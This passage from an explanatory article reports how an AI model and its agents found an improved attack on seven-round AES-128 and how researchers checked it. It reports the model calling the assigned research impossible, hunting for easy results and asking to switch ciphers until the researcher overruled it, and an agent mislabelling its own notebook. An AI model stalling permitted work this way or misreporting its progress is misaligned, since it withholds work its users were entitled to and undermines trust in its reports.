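According to Anthropic's account of the key session, the agents worked in batches, each with a role and a written brief. Explorers tried many mechanisms at once, inventors looked for new kinds of attack, and critics reviewed the other agents' reports. They left their findings in shared folders, and the next batch began by reading them.

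The agent in the released session had 30 processor cores, up to 24 hours, and a copy of AES with an adjustable number of rounds. It also had a program that encrypted and decrypted blocks under a secret key and counted every request, so the agent could test an attack on a version with fewer rounds as a real attacker would. The program would check at most 16 guesses at the key, which prevented the agent from finding the key through repeated guesses.

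Other rules discouraged inflated claims. The scaffold counted a result as validated only if it held for all three random keys tested. An agent that reported an attack had to name any published attack that was at least as good in data, time and memory.

The folders also contained a table of the best published attacks, with a remark that anything faster than 2^99 on seven rounds would be notable. Some of this background was wrong. The table still gave the uncorrected time for the rival impossible-differential attack. One agent's brief listed the complexity of a seven-round Square attack as 2^69, but the agent worked out that it was about 2^120.

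### Getting the model to try

At first, the model would not engage with the problem, claiming that improving the cryptanalysis of AES was impossible. Anthropic quotes final messages from the early runs. In one, the model called five and six rounds "just genuinely hard" and said that a different outcome would need a different target. In another, it said it had found nothing because there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied block cipher.

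The model had some reason for pessimism, since no one had beaten the fastest seven-round attack in thirteen years. But the early runs had not looked for a new idea, and the difficulty of finding an easy attack is little evidence of whether a new idea might work.

The researcher replied that models in general "tend to think it is impossible to solve", so they don't try and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its own harness, adding instructions to search for novel ideas. This produced some ideas for improving attacks on six rounds.

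Next, the researcher asked, "why not do aes-128 r7?", and added that the whole point was to beat existing approaches. Over the next three days, the model produced several hundred million tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) and received only three more messages that Anthropic considers substantive.

A few hours after the switch to seven rounds, the model was still searching for simple attacks, and the researcher told it, "we want to find new attacks". The next morning, the model proposed moving to a different cipher. The researcher replied, "no we don't want to change the targets", and reminded it that the result had to be worth publishing. In the last message, that night, the researcher repeated that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

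The model found the idea three days after the switch, or possibly three days after the last message (Anthropic's wording allows either reading). The agents then spent a few more days refining it into the attack that Nasr and Carlini describe. By then the agents had produced a billion tokens. Over a week, that is about 1,650 tokens per second, far more than one copy of a model could write. The cost works out to about $100 per million output tokens.

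Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the prompts, including their spelling mistakes, were the best part of the announcement. He says the model worked for 60 hours, but Anthropic gave that figure for a separate project, an attack on the HAWK digital signature scheme.

### A search for a new kind of attack

The account of the key session is a version the model rewrote for clarity, not a transcript, and no person edited anything except the abstract. According to Anthropic, the rewrite keeps every action the agent took but summarises the programs it ran and their output. The account is therefore better evidence of what the agent did than of what it was thinking at each point. The agent's own notes also need some care, because it labelled the last entry in its notebook "Hour 6" although the whole session lasted about 19 minutes.

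The agent's role was inventor, and its task was to find a new family of attacks on six-round AES, as original as differential cryptanalysis was in 1990. It could not use any of five existing families as its main approach: following differences, looking for linear correlations, summing over structured sets of texts, building large tables and solving equations. Other agents had already tried about 200 variants of these families on six rounds, and none beat the best published attack in data, time or memory.

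The ban on tables excluded the method that the finished attack uses. It also forced the agent to look elsewhere.

The brief suggested that the agent look for a new object to follow through the rounds, because earlier families of attacks had begun that way. Differential cryptanalysis, for example, follows pairs of texts, and the Square attack follows whole sets. The agent was to choose an object, work out what one round does to it and measure how many rounds its structure lasted. Any new object that still showed some structure after four rounds would count as a success, even without an attack.

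### What the earlier agents had left

The agent began by reading the notes from the previous batch. They listed twelve validated results, none of which improved on a published attack. Most were arguments that a particular approach could not work. For instance, six reports had separately concluded that Square-type attacks on seven rounds have a complexity of at least 2^128.

Another agent had checked 16 ways to position a table attack on seven rounds and found that each required guessing the same number of key bytes. This result agrees with Derbez and Fouque's much larger search.

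A critic had reviewed the batch on 9 April 2026 and found only one result worth developing, a shortcut through the key schedule that could extend the record six-round attack from part of the key to all of it, with about three times the work. The critic recommended that the model stop trying to combine the batch's smaller results into a six-round attack.

Four earlier inventors had also left reports on how often intermediate bytes coincide, how many bits of the ciphertexts are independent, and how the columns of the grid relate to one another after three rounds. The new agent noticed that none of them had tracked a quantity based on multiplication in the AES field, so it decided to explore one.

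The gap was smaller than the agent suggested. Two of the four had already split the S-box into inversion and the linear map L, and had used the fact that multiplying a byte by a constant divides its inverse by the same constant. The new agent had access to both results.

### From discarded ideas to the cross-ratio

Before writing any code, the agent considered more than twenty objects. It rejected many because each turned out to be one of the five excluded families in another form.

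One candidate was the ratio of two bytes. Inversion only turns this ratio upside down, but adding a key byte destroys it. The agent also recalled that cryptographers had introduced attacks based on such ratios in 2002.

The agent then tried following the XOR of two bytes together with their product. Inversion changes these two values predictably, because x^−1 ⊕ y^−1 = (x ⊕ y)/(x·y). But the XOR and product together determine both bytes, so following them is no simpler than following the bytes themselves. The agent dropped the idea, but the finished attack relies on the same identity to relate the attacker's bytes to the table.

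The agent also set aside sums of powers of the output bytes, classing them as a version of the Square attack, but they later became part of the fingerprint.

The agent kept returning to multiplication because of an asymmetry in the S-box. The objects used in most attacks on AES are easy to follow through the S-box's linear map L but hard to follow through inversion. The agent was looking for an object that was easy to follow through inversion but hard to follow through L.

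The agent needed a quantity that stays the same under both inversion and the addition of an unknown key byte. These two operations generate all the Möbius transformations of the field, which can move any three different values to any other three, so no useful quantity computed from only two or three bytes stays the same under all of them. The cross-ratio, which is computed from four bytes, does. The agent had arrived at the same quantity that Bao and colleagues use in their attack.

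### Nineteen minutes of tests

The agent predicted how the cross-ratio would behave in each round and then wrote a program to check. It encrypted four plaintexts that differed in one byte and computed a cross-ratio at every position in the grid.

After the first round, all four affected bytes had the same cross-ratio. After the second, the four bytes within each column shared a cross-ratio. Both patterns held in all 1,000 trials with random keys, but no recognisable pattern remained after three rounds.

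One reason is that column mixing in the third round combines bytes with different cross-ratios. The other is that L makes the cross-ratio almost random in a single step. A cross-ratio can take 254 values, so its uncertainty is at most 7.989 bits, and the agent measured 7.973 bits after L even when it knew the value before L. The agent also realised that the two-round pattern was not a new property of AES, because it follows from the known way one changed byte spreads through the grid.

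Two other results briefly looked like discoveries. In one test, the cross-ratios before and after encryption agreed about 1.17% of the time, three times as often as expected. The agent became suspicious because the excess was the same after three, four and five rounds, while a real weakness should fade as rounds are added. It replaced AES with a random function and got the same result. The cause was a bug in the agent's program, which did not exclude some sets of four bytes in which two were equal.

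The second surprising result came from a real effect. The agent treated the 16 bytes of the grid as functions of one changing plaintext byte and tested whether any of them, multiplied by constants and XORed together, always gave the same value. After three rounds this happened in 745 of 50,000 trials, while for random functions it would almost never happen. The agent traced the effect to the two 1s among the multipliers in column mixing, which occasionally make two bytes identical. It described the effect as "not fundamentally new". The effect was a special case of a result by one of the earlier inventors, and it disappeared after four rounds.

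After four more attempts to get past two rounds, the agent wrote its final report. It recorded two rounds of structure, half of what the brief required, and claimed no attack. It also said that no new family of attacks could come from following an algebraic property of single bytes. At one point it dropped a possible experiment partly because its budget was running low, but it stopped with more than 23 of its 24 hours unused.

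### The step that the agent missed

The agent had the main ingredient of the new attack but wrongly thought that L would scramble the cross-ratio before an attacker could see it. An attacker can undo L on the visible bytes and so get the cross-ratio of the bytes that entered the S-box. Key bytes added before or after the S-box don't change the cross-ratio.

The agent almost saw this. In its final report, it suggested that the cross-ratio might remove the last two round keys "for free" and could be combined with another method for the middle rounds. It then checked the claim and wrongly concluded that the cross-ratio would remove only one key in practice, because it thought undoing L would require values that depend on the other key. The attacker can undo L without those values. The agent considered correcting the passage but left it in the report, where later agents could read it.

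According to Anthropic, later agents used the report to develop the rest of the attack. The released session ends before that work, so it does not show how they connected the cross-ratio to the table. They must have returned to the method the inventor's brief had excluded, and seen that the cross-ratio, or something like it, did not need to survive several rounds, because only one S-box separates the ninth key byte from the table. They still had to turn this into a fingerprint that ignores the order of the values and is quick to compute.

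Anthropic writes that the model found the key idea in this session and then validated it mathematically and computationally. The agent did validate the two-round pattern, but it did not show that the idea could speed up an attack. The shared notes let other agents reconsider the idea after its inventor had dismissed it. In the HAWK project, one agent also rejected the central idea as infeasible, and another found a way to use it.

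### How much did people contribute?

Anthropic says the model discovered the attack "almost entirely autonomously", which is a fair description of the mathematics. None of the five published messages contains a technical suggestion, and the researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, had to spend several hundred hours learning enough of it to check the attack and write the paper. Anthropic may not have published everything the researcher wrote, since it counts only "substantive" prompts during the seven-round work and cuts a passage from one of them.

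The model's work looks less autonomous if autonomy includes deciding what to work on and when to stop. People chose AES, built the first scaffold and paid for a long search that had produced nothing publishable. The model first called the task impossible, then looked for simple attacks, then requested a different cipher, and each time the researcher sent it back to the original goal. If the researcher had accepted any of those responses, the model would probably not have found the attack.

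The move to seven rounds was especially important because table attacks are the fastest known attacks on seven rounds but not on six. A faster way to search a table was therefore much more useful at seven rounds. The researcher suggested seven rounds to get a publishable result and gave no sign of knowing that the S-box would help.

Within those limits, the model made many of the decisions that a research leader would normally make. It rewrote the harness, so it probably also wrote the inventor's brief, including the ban on tables and the demand for a new object to follow. It also did more than carry out the researcher's latest request. The inventor was still working on six rounds even though its folders already contained reports on seven, and that six-round work produced the idea that improved the seven-round attack.

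## How was an attack that cannot be run checked?

The search phase of the new attack takes about 2^89 encryptions. A machine that did a trillion encryptions a second would need about 20 million years, and the attacker would first have to collect 2^105 chosen plaintexts. So nobody can check the attack by picking a key and seeing whether the attack finds it. Nasr and Carlini tested it in pieces, and ran it from start to finish only on a much smaller cipher.

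The new fingerprint could fail in two ways. The first is that the right guess might not match its table entry, so the attack would miss the key. Algebra rules this out except in the special cases involving zero, because the formula for g shows that both sides compute the same fingerprint. A computer can also check the formula easily, since it depends only on the bytes s and a, which have 65,536 combinations.

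The other danger is that wrong guesses match too often. By the paper's figures, testing a guess takes the work of about 2.5 encryptions, and rejecting a false match takes about 13. With the 13-byte fingerprint, the attacker should get one false match in roughly 2,000 guesses, which adds almost nothing to the total work. If the true rate were 400 times higher, the search would take twice as long. No proof rules this out, because the rate depends on how random the bytes look after a wrong guess. Most of the tests concern that randomness.

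### Billions of random collections

A twelve-byte fingerprint carries twelve bytes of information only if none of its bytes can be worked out from the others. To look for relations between the bytes, Nasr and Carlini generated three billion random collections of 255 bytes, computed each one's power-sum fingerprint and counted the pairs of fingerprints that began with the same bytes. Three billion collections form 4.5 × 10^18 pairs, so even very rare coincidences should turn up. If the bytes are independent, about 64 pairs should agree in the first seven bytes, and 64 did.

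The same test exposed a defect in the version with an extra zero, which the attack needs for about half of all right pairs. This time about 130,000 pairs agreed in the first seven bytes. Adding the zero gives several of the power sums a common factor, so the first six bytes of the fingerprint nearly determine the seventh. This loss of information helped persuade the authors to use the standard form.

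They then tested the standard form on three billion collections of each kind, with and without the extra zero. Each bit of its 256-bit string is 1 only about 43% of the time, so a byte should carry about 7.79 bits of information instead of 8. Without the extra zero, the measurements stayed within 0.015 bits of this prediction for up to six bytes. With it, they were 0.66 bits lower. The whole loss was in the first byte, because each side computes two possible strings and keeps the smaller, which makes small first bytes more common. Extending the measurements to all 13 bytes gives 101.2 bits without the extra zero and 100.6 with it, both above the target of 97.

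The check is weakest where it extends the result beyond the bytes tested. Three billion collections are too few to test more than seven bytes, and most of the defect in the power-sum fingerprint appeared only at the seventh. If one of the last six bytes of the standard form were redundant in the same way, the search would take about 50% longer. If two were redundant, it would take over 100 times as long, unless the attacker stored longer fingerprints. There is less reason to expect redundancy in the standard form, because it is a rearranged string of bits rather than a set of ratios that can share factors. But the test can't rule it out, and it used random collections rather than ones produced by AES.

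### Every guess for four key bytes

For the next test, Nasr and Carlini chose one random key for seven-round AES-128 and computed the fingerprint that the table would hold for a particular set of 256 messages. Then they tried all 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) values of the four last-round key bytes that the attacker has to guess. Only the right value gave a matching fingerprint.

The near misses are more informative than the single match because they show whether wrong guesses behave like random ones. With the power-sum fingerprint, the closest wrong guesses agreed with the true fingerprint in five of its twelve bytes. There were three such guesses, about the 3.07 expected by chance. Getting three of the four key bytes right didn't help, since none of the 1,020 guesses that did so matched the fingerprint in more than one byte.

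They repeated the test on a new key with the 13-byte standard form. Again only the right guess matched. Three wrong guesses came closest, each agreeing in five bytes, where the predicted number of such guesses was 4.1. They based this prediction on the match rate they had measured for each byte, so the test shows that the bytes behave independently but is weaker evidence on whether each byte's rate agrees with theory.

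This test therefore used one key and one table entry for each fingerprint. The four guessed bytes at the plaintext end were also always correct, but in the attack they would usually be wrong.

In a further experiment, the authors built 2^36 genuine table entries for seven-round AES-128, looked up 2^34 genuine wrong candidates among them, and found no matches. They also found no duplicates among the entries. The lookups amount to 2^70 comparisons, but the attack relies on a false match being rarer than about one in 2^90, so the experiment would have revealed only a gross failure of the fingerprint.

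### A complete attack on a miniature AES

In 2005, the cryptographers Cid, Murphy and Robshaw described a family of small ciphers built like AES. Nasr and Carlini used one with seven rounds and a two-by-two grid of cells, each with six bits instead of eight. Like the AES S-box, its S-box inverts each cell in a finite field, here with 64 elements, and then applies an affine map. The key has 24 bits, so trying all of the roughly 17 million keys is far easier than building the attack's table, which has 71 billion entries. They attacked this cipher to see whether all the parts of the attack work together.

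The authors ran the whole attack on eight random keys without using any knowledge of them. They requested sets of 4,096 chosen plaintexts, filtered the pairs, guessed the outer key cells, computed fingerprints and searched the table. The attack found all eight keys, in 45 to 134 seconds each. Of the 14 sets of plaintexts used, six contained no right pair and, as expected, produced no key.

The table was stored as a Bloom filter to save memory. A Bloom filter never misses a stored item but wrongly reports some others as present. Here that happened in about 2.3% of single lookups, or 4.6% of guesses, since each guess needs two lookups. Wrong guesses produced a hit 4.603% of the time and random fingerprints 4.602%, which supports the assumption that a wrong guess looks random.

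In a larger run, the authors used the same 50 keys to compare the new attack with the optimised and published forms of the 2013 attack.

| | New attack | 2013 attack, optimised | 2013 attack, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys recovered | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Table lookups per key | 21.5 million | 1.37 billion | 1.37 billion |
| Time to build the table | 27 minutes | 14 minutes | 16 minutes |
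| Mean time per key afterwards | 38 seconds | 680 seconds | 757 seconds |
| Median time per key afterwards | 36 seconds | 517 seconds | 571 seconds |

The new attack made 64 times fewer lookups, which matches the factor of 2^6 expected in theory from removing one six-bit cell from the guess. The mean running time fell by a factor of 18 to 20, and the median by a factor of 14 to 16. Time fell less than lookups partly because, on this cipher, the new fingerprint takes about twice as long to compute as a multiset.

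Those times exclude building the table, which takes about twice as long in the new attack as in the old one. With that included, recovering a single key of the miniature cipher takes about 28 minutes with the new attack and 25 with the optimised 2013 attack. Over 50 keys, the new attack is about ten times faster, even counting the time to build the table. On AES-128 it should be faster even for a single key, because in the old attack, testing candidates would take far longer than building the table.

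The miniature also tested how the attack handles false matches. With exact fingerprints stored in place of the Bloom filter, about one lookup in 5,700 gave a false match, compared with one in 230 million for the 2013 multisets, and the attack rejected all the false matches.

Some features of the full attack don't fit on such a small grid. The attack on AES-128 varies two diagonals of the plaintext, but the miniature has only two, and varying both would use up every possible plaintext. So the authors ran the simpler pattern with one diagonal and one differing cell. They also could not use the power-sum fingerprint, because in a field of 64 elements the fingerprint has only four usable ratios, or 24 bits.

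### The real cipher, with two shortcuts

Nasr and Carlini also recovered complete keys from real seven-round AES-128, but only by letting the test program use the known key to skip the two parts that nobody can carry out.

One of those parts is the table, which would have 2^88 entries. The program instead uses the key to find the internal bytes of one message, then builds only the entry that ought to match and some decoys. The authors argue that this can't make a broken attack look as if it finds the right entry, because the full table would contain the same entry and the program builds it by the same procedure, which takes no key bytes as input. They concede that the shortcut doesn't show what the other entries would do, and they rely on the random collections to check for false matches.

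The program also skips the search through 2^105 plaintexts for a right pair, and instead uses the key to choose a suitable message directly. It doesn't use the key after that. The authors consider this shortcut safe because the new attack collects and filters its pairs exactly as the 2013 attack did, so any fault in those steps would also be in the earlier attack.

They ran this test on 50 random keys, with about 16,600 guesses for each key, only one of them correct. The program recovered all 50 keys. Each time, it found the matching entry, calculated s and the missing ninth byte, completed the last round key, worked back to the original key and confirmed it with a trial encryption. This is the strongest evidence that the steps that follow finding a right pair work on real AES, not only on a miniature.

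None of the 1.66 million lookups gave a false match, but this is weak evidence because the table had too few entries for one to be likely. The same number of lookups in the full table should give about 400 false matches. The 50 successes also don't rule out occasional failures, since an attack that failed on 3% of keys would still succeed 50 times in a row about one time in five. According to the paper, the attack should fail when s is zero, which should happen in one attempt in 256, but this case did not occur in the tests.

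The expected number of right pairs in 2^105 plaintexts has been calculated but not confirmed by experiment. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of successive steps as if they were independent. This is standard in the field, and the 2013 attack does the same.

The authors also tested the time estimates. They recomputed about 63 million values produced by the shortcut for building the table and found no errors. On 160,000 real AES pairs, storing partly decrypted bytes left an average of 0.4884 lookups per value, as predicted. They measured how often the short fingerprint in the balanced version of the attack works on 300 million right pairs, and the results matched the predicted 89% and 99%. They counted the entries in that version's 480 tables but did not build the tables.

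### What the Lean theorem proves

The paper also includes a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check each step. By this theorem, if 255 values are drawn uniformly at random from a field with 256 elements, the chance that their full standard form is on any given list of N standard forms is at most N × 2^−200.

The proof is a counting argument that starts with an upper limit on how many collections can produce any particular 256-bit string of odd and even counts. A standard form represents at most 65,280 such strings, one for each combination of scaling and shift. Multiplying the limit by 65,280 therefore gives a limit for one form, and multiplying that by the number of stored forms gives a limit for the whole list. With 2^89 stored forms and 2^88 lookups, the expected number of false matches is at most 2^−23, or about one in eight million.

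The real attack should produce far more false matches than that, because its table holds only the first 13 bytes of each standard form, and two different forms can begin with the same 13 bytes. The theorem also assumes that a wrong guess yields uniformly random values, which nobody has proved for AES. Nasr and Carlini write, "We cannot directly prove the property that we actually need." The attacks of 2010 and 2013 needed the same assumption.

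The theorem does rule out a flaw in the standard form itself, such as a large family of unrelated collections that all have the same standard form. This is useful, particularly given the defect in the power sums, but the estimate of false matches still rests on the experiments.

Some descriptions overstate what the theorem proves. The paper's overview mentions a Lean proof that the attack will reject wrong keys with high probability, but omits the two qualifications that appear later. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* describes a Lean theorem that checks the formula for g, but the theorem printed in the paper doesn't involve that formula or the AES S-box.

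### The people who checked it

Nasr and Carlini write that they designed the calculations and asked a language model to carry out the experiments. A model therefore did much of the testing of a model's attack, and the same misunderstanding could in principle have affected both the attack and the tests. This risk is smaller for tests that recover a key than for those that measure the rate of false matches. Anyone can check a recovered key by using it to decrypt, but the measured rate depends on the counting code being correct.

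The authors released their code so that others can repeat the experiments. According to The Hacker News (2026), the code covers each experiment in the paper and has separate implementations in C, Python and Rust to test the individual claims. It runs the complete attack on the miniature cipher but not on AES-128.

By Anthropic's account, the two researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident in the method.

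The six cryptographers in the paper's acknowledgements are Orr Dunkelman, Patrick Derbez, Jérémy Jean, Eyal Ronen, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir. Derbez and Jean are two of the three designers of the 2013 attack, and Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir wrote the 2010 paper it builds on. Ronen worked with those three on later attacks against shortened AES.

The paper thanks six people "for comments on an early draft", which could mean anything from correcting the history to going through every step, so it is unclear how much they checked. Anthropic says in its announcement that it consulted academics "to confirm the validity of our findings". But that sentence also covers the attack on the HAWK signature scheme, and it does not name the academics or say what they confirmed. Neither the announcement nor the paper quotes any of the six.

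The six who saw a draft included two designers of the 2013 attack, who would probably have caught a basic misreading of it. Smaller mistakes did reach the published paper, such as the wrong table size in the timing comparison, but they may not have been in that draft.

The HAWK result had a much clearer confirmation. The Hacker News reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack on 29 July, the day after the announcement, and withdrew their scheme from NIST's selection process. They had known of the attack since June. It recovers keys of a small version of HAWK in a few hours.

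*An improved attack on 7-round AES* noted on 30 July that broad independent review had only just begun. The cross-ratio paper by Bao and colleagues improves the 2013 attack in a similar way, which makes the central idea more credible but does not verify the new fingerprints or the factor of 200 to 800. Anthropic lists only one edit to its announcement, a correction to an academic affiliation on 29 July.

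### Verification as the bottleneck

Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, argued the day after the announcement that checking results had become the bottleneck. In his experience, models are good at producing real results but much better at producing results that only look real, so they often increase the need for human attention. He finds an attack like the one on HAWK very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. He thought it was unclear how real the AES attack's speedup was. The timings of the attack's main operations remove much of that doubt, but they don't replace a complete run.

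Claude Mythos Preview also found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. Anthropic says it is much more confident in the LEA attack than in the AES one, although the LEA attack is newer and less fully understood, because that attack recovers randomly chosen keys on an ordinary desktop computer.

Computer-checked proofs could replace some of the work, but Green warns that they depend heavily on the theorem's wording, and that an expert often has to judge whether that wording is right. For example, the proof of the Lean theorem for AES can be flawless without establishing the rate of false matches for the 13 bytes that the attack stores.

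Nasr and Carlini call on cryptographers to formalise their attack techniques, so that a program could check an attack without running it. They estimate that this would have let them produce the paper about ten times faster. Aumasson agrees, partly because too many papers in the field use new notation for what is fundamentally the same method. With a shared formal language, a program could check the algebra, the counts of guesses and the treatment of special cases. It would not prove that wrong guesses look random, so cryptographers would still have to state that as an assumption and test it by experiment.

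## Why does full AES remain secure?

The new attack covers seven of AES-128's ten rounds, and nobody has published a way to extend it to eight. Even at seven rounds, it needs far more data than any system encrypts under one key. Against all ten rounds, an attacker can do little better than try every key.

### Why the attack stops at seven rounds

The attack's table covers four rounds. To attack a cipher with more rounds, the attacker has to undo the extra ones at either end by guessing the key bytes those rounds use.

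Nasr and Carlini show that the number of guesses grows quickly with more rounds. Against five rounds, the table covers the first four. The attacker guesses one byte of the key used before round one, which sets the order of the list, and one byte of the last round key, for a total of 2^16, or 65,536, guesses. Because column mixing makes each byte depend on four others, adding one round at each end raises the number of guessed bytes to nine by their count, or 2^72 guesses.

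Extending the attack to an eighth round would require guessing all sixteen bytes of the last round key. To find one byte that left round five, the attacker needs a whole column from the end of round six. The row shift in round seven sends the four bytes of that column to four different columns, and undoing the mixing in those columns requires every byte of the block. Guessing sixteen key bytes is no better than trying all 2^128 keys, because any complete AES-128 round key reveals the original key.

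As at seven rounds, the differences in a right pair rule out many of these guesses, but not enough. In 2013, Derbez, Fouque and Jean also attacked eight rounds of AES-192 and AES-256, whose longer keys make slower attacks worthwhile. Those attacks take 2^172 and 2^196 encryptions, compared with 2^99 for seven rounds of AES-128. The Möbius bridge reduces the work by a factor of less than 2^10.

The attacker could instead extend the table to cover five rounds, but this adds another sixteen unknown bytes to each entry. Derbez and colleagues used a table of this kind in an attack on nine rounds of AES-256 that needs 2^203 time and memory.

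Making the seven-round attack faster brings an eight-round attack hardly any closer, though this doesn't prove that ten rounds will resist every attack. To reach eight rounds, an attacker would have to avoid guessing many key bytes at once, and the bridge works only for a byte that is a single S-box away from the table.

### More data than anyone will encrypt

At one terabyte per second, the attack's 2^105 chosen plaintexts would take about 20 trillion years to send. Even the balanced version's 2^96.1 plaintexts would take 43 billion years.

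All of these blocks must also use the same key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* notes that this is far outside the recommended limits for AES. Common standards tell systems to change keys after much less data:

| Standard or attack | Blocks under one key | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| SSH, for remote logins (recommended limit) | 2^32 | 69 gigabytes |
| TLS 1.3, for secure websites, with AES-GCM | about 2^34.5 | 390 gigabytes |
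| NIST's maximum for AES-GCM with random nonces | just under 2^64 | 295 million terabytes |
| New attack, balanced version | 2^96.1 | 1.4 × 10^30 |
| New attack, main version | 2^105 | 6.5 × 10^32 |

The attack needs about 2^70 times as much data as TLS 1.3 allows under one key. TLS limits the data because any cipher with 128-bit blocks, however strong, starts to leak information when it encrypts too many of them. Among 2^64 random blocks, there is a good chance that two are the same. In CBC, an older way of using AES, two identical ciphertext blocks reveal the XOR of two plaintext blocks. A system encrypting the 2^105 blocks that the attack needs under one key would therefore have serious problems long before it finished.

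In 2024, NIST proposed standardising a version of Rijndael with 256-bit blocks, partly because some systems now handle enough data for AES's 128-bit block size to be a limitation.

Many real systems also don't let the attacker choose the cipher's inputs. GCM, the most common way of using AES on the web, encrypts blocks that each combine a nonce (a value that must never repeat under the same key) with a counter, then XORs the results with the data. An attacker who picks the data learns the AES output for those blocks, but the data never goes through AES, so the attacker can't make the system encrypt the sets of inputs that the attack requires.

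### The attack on all ten rounds

The best single-key attacks on full AES use the biclique method, which Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger introduced in 2011 in *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*. These attacks still test every key, but they avoid repeating work that similar keys have in common. According to Nasr and Carlini, they reduce the work by about two bits.

The attacker divides the 2^128 keys into 2^112 groups of 65,536 and arranges each group in a grid of 256 rows and 256 columns. For each group, the attacker finds 256 ciphertexts, one for each row, and 256 possible states of the block at the end of round seven, one for each column, such that each key in the grid turns its column's state into its row's ciphertext over the last three rounds. The states and ciphertexts form a biclique, a network in which every member of one set connects to every member of another.

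The attacker needs only about 512 short calculations to build all 65,536 connections in the biclique. The changes to the key from row to row and from column to column affect different S-boxes in those three rounds, so the attacker can work out their effects separately and combine them.

The attacker then has the defender decrypt the 256 ciphertexts. If a key is right, encrypting its row's plaintext for seven rounds gives its column's state. To test this, the attacker works forward from the plaintext and backward from the state and checks whether the two results agree on a single byte in between. Most S-box outputs are the same as for other keys in the same row or column, so the attacker stores them and recalculates only the rest. Testing a key this way takes a little over a quarter of the work of a full encryption.

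The whole attack takes 2^126.18 encryptions and 2^88 chosen ciphertexts, which makes it about 3.5 times faster than exhaustive search. At a trillion encryptions a second, it would take about 3 × 10^18 years, compared with about 10^19 for exhaustive search. Tao and Wu reduced the time to 2^126.01 encryptions in 2015.

Researchers have found similar small savings for many other ciphers, so most of them treat the biclique attack as a faster way of trying every key rather than as a break. The attack does not reveal a weakness specific to AES and offers no obvious way to avoid testing all the keys.

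### Longer keys, quantum computers and faulty devices

Nasr and Carlini's attack applies only to AES-128. The biclique attack also works on full AES-192, taking 2^189.7 encryptions, and full AES-256, taking 2^254.4. Other single-key attacks reach nine of the twelve rounds of AES-192 and ten of the fourteen rounds of AES-256, though the ten-round attack is only about eight times faster than exhaustive search. AES-256 is weaker when the attacker can get encryptions under related keys. In 2009, Biryukov and Khovratovich described an attack on all fourteen rounds that takes 2^99.5 time and data and uses four keys with relations chosen by the attacker. Systems that generate their keys at random don't give attackers this opportunity.

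A large quantum computer could search for a key with Grover's algorithm, which takes about the square root of the usual number of steps. That is roughly 2^64 steps for AES-128 and 2^128 for AES-256, and the steps have to run one after another. At a million steps a second, the AES-128 search would take about 460,000 years, and sharing it among 10,000 quantum computers would make it only 100 times faster. NIST uses the difficulty of finding an AES-128 key as the benchmark for the lowest security level in its post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

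Flaws in software and hardware are a much more realistic danger. Osvik, Shamir and Tromer showed in 2006 that a program running on the same computer as a disk-encryption system could find its full AES key after 65 milliseconds of measurements. The program measured which parts of the processor's fast memory the encryption had used, and this revealed which S-box entries it had looked up. Modern processors have AES instructions that avoid such lookups, but attackers can also measure a device's power use or steal the key. Adding rounds to the cipher would not prevent these attacks.

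### Do the December 2026 warnings concern AES?

On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

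Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are keeping their methods secret, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the statement names no affected algorithm.

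The public evidence suggests that the newly found weaknesses are in public-key cryptography, not AES. Public-key algorithms such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography let two computers agree on a secret key over an open connection, or prove who signed a message. The computers then usually encrypt the data with a symmetric cipher such as AES. Post-quantum standards replace the public-key algorithms but leave AES in place, so switching to them would not fix a weakness in AES. According to Anthropic, these standards use different mathematics and don't share the newly found weaknesses.

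The NSA's guidance supports this reading. The agency tells operators to check the algorithms they use for key establishment, signatures and certificates, which are all uses of public-key cryptography. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) notes that the NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes most elliptic curves but not RSA, and infers that 256-bit elliptic curves "are likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

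Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the same larger curves and RSA keys. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes the continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI systems have not made progress on factoring large numbers. In Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the head of Cloudflare, an internet company that had received a briefing, advises people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, a widely used curve, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. These commentators disagree about which public-key algorithms are affected, but none suggests that AES is.

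On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. Soghoian criticises NIST for naming no algorithms and referring only to "quantum-vulnerable" standards. NIST has used that term for public-key algorithms. In a 2024 draft of its transition plan, NIST said it did not expect to need to move away from its symmetric standards, which include AES.

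The companies and agencies have not published the list of affected algorithms, so one can only infer that AES is not on it. The inference is strong, because their advice would make little sense if AES were the problem.

Roberta Faux, head of cryptography at the security company Arqit, told Live Science (*AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption*) that nobody needs to change their key sizes or switch to different cryptography because of the July attack on seven rounds. Anthropic's papers on lattice cryptography, published on 30 November, are separate from that attack and concern public-key algorithms.

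A weakness in public-key cryptography can still expose data that AES encrypted. An attacker who records a connection and later breaks its key exchange gets the AES key and can decrypt the recorded traffic without attacking AES.

### Could a model break AES?

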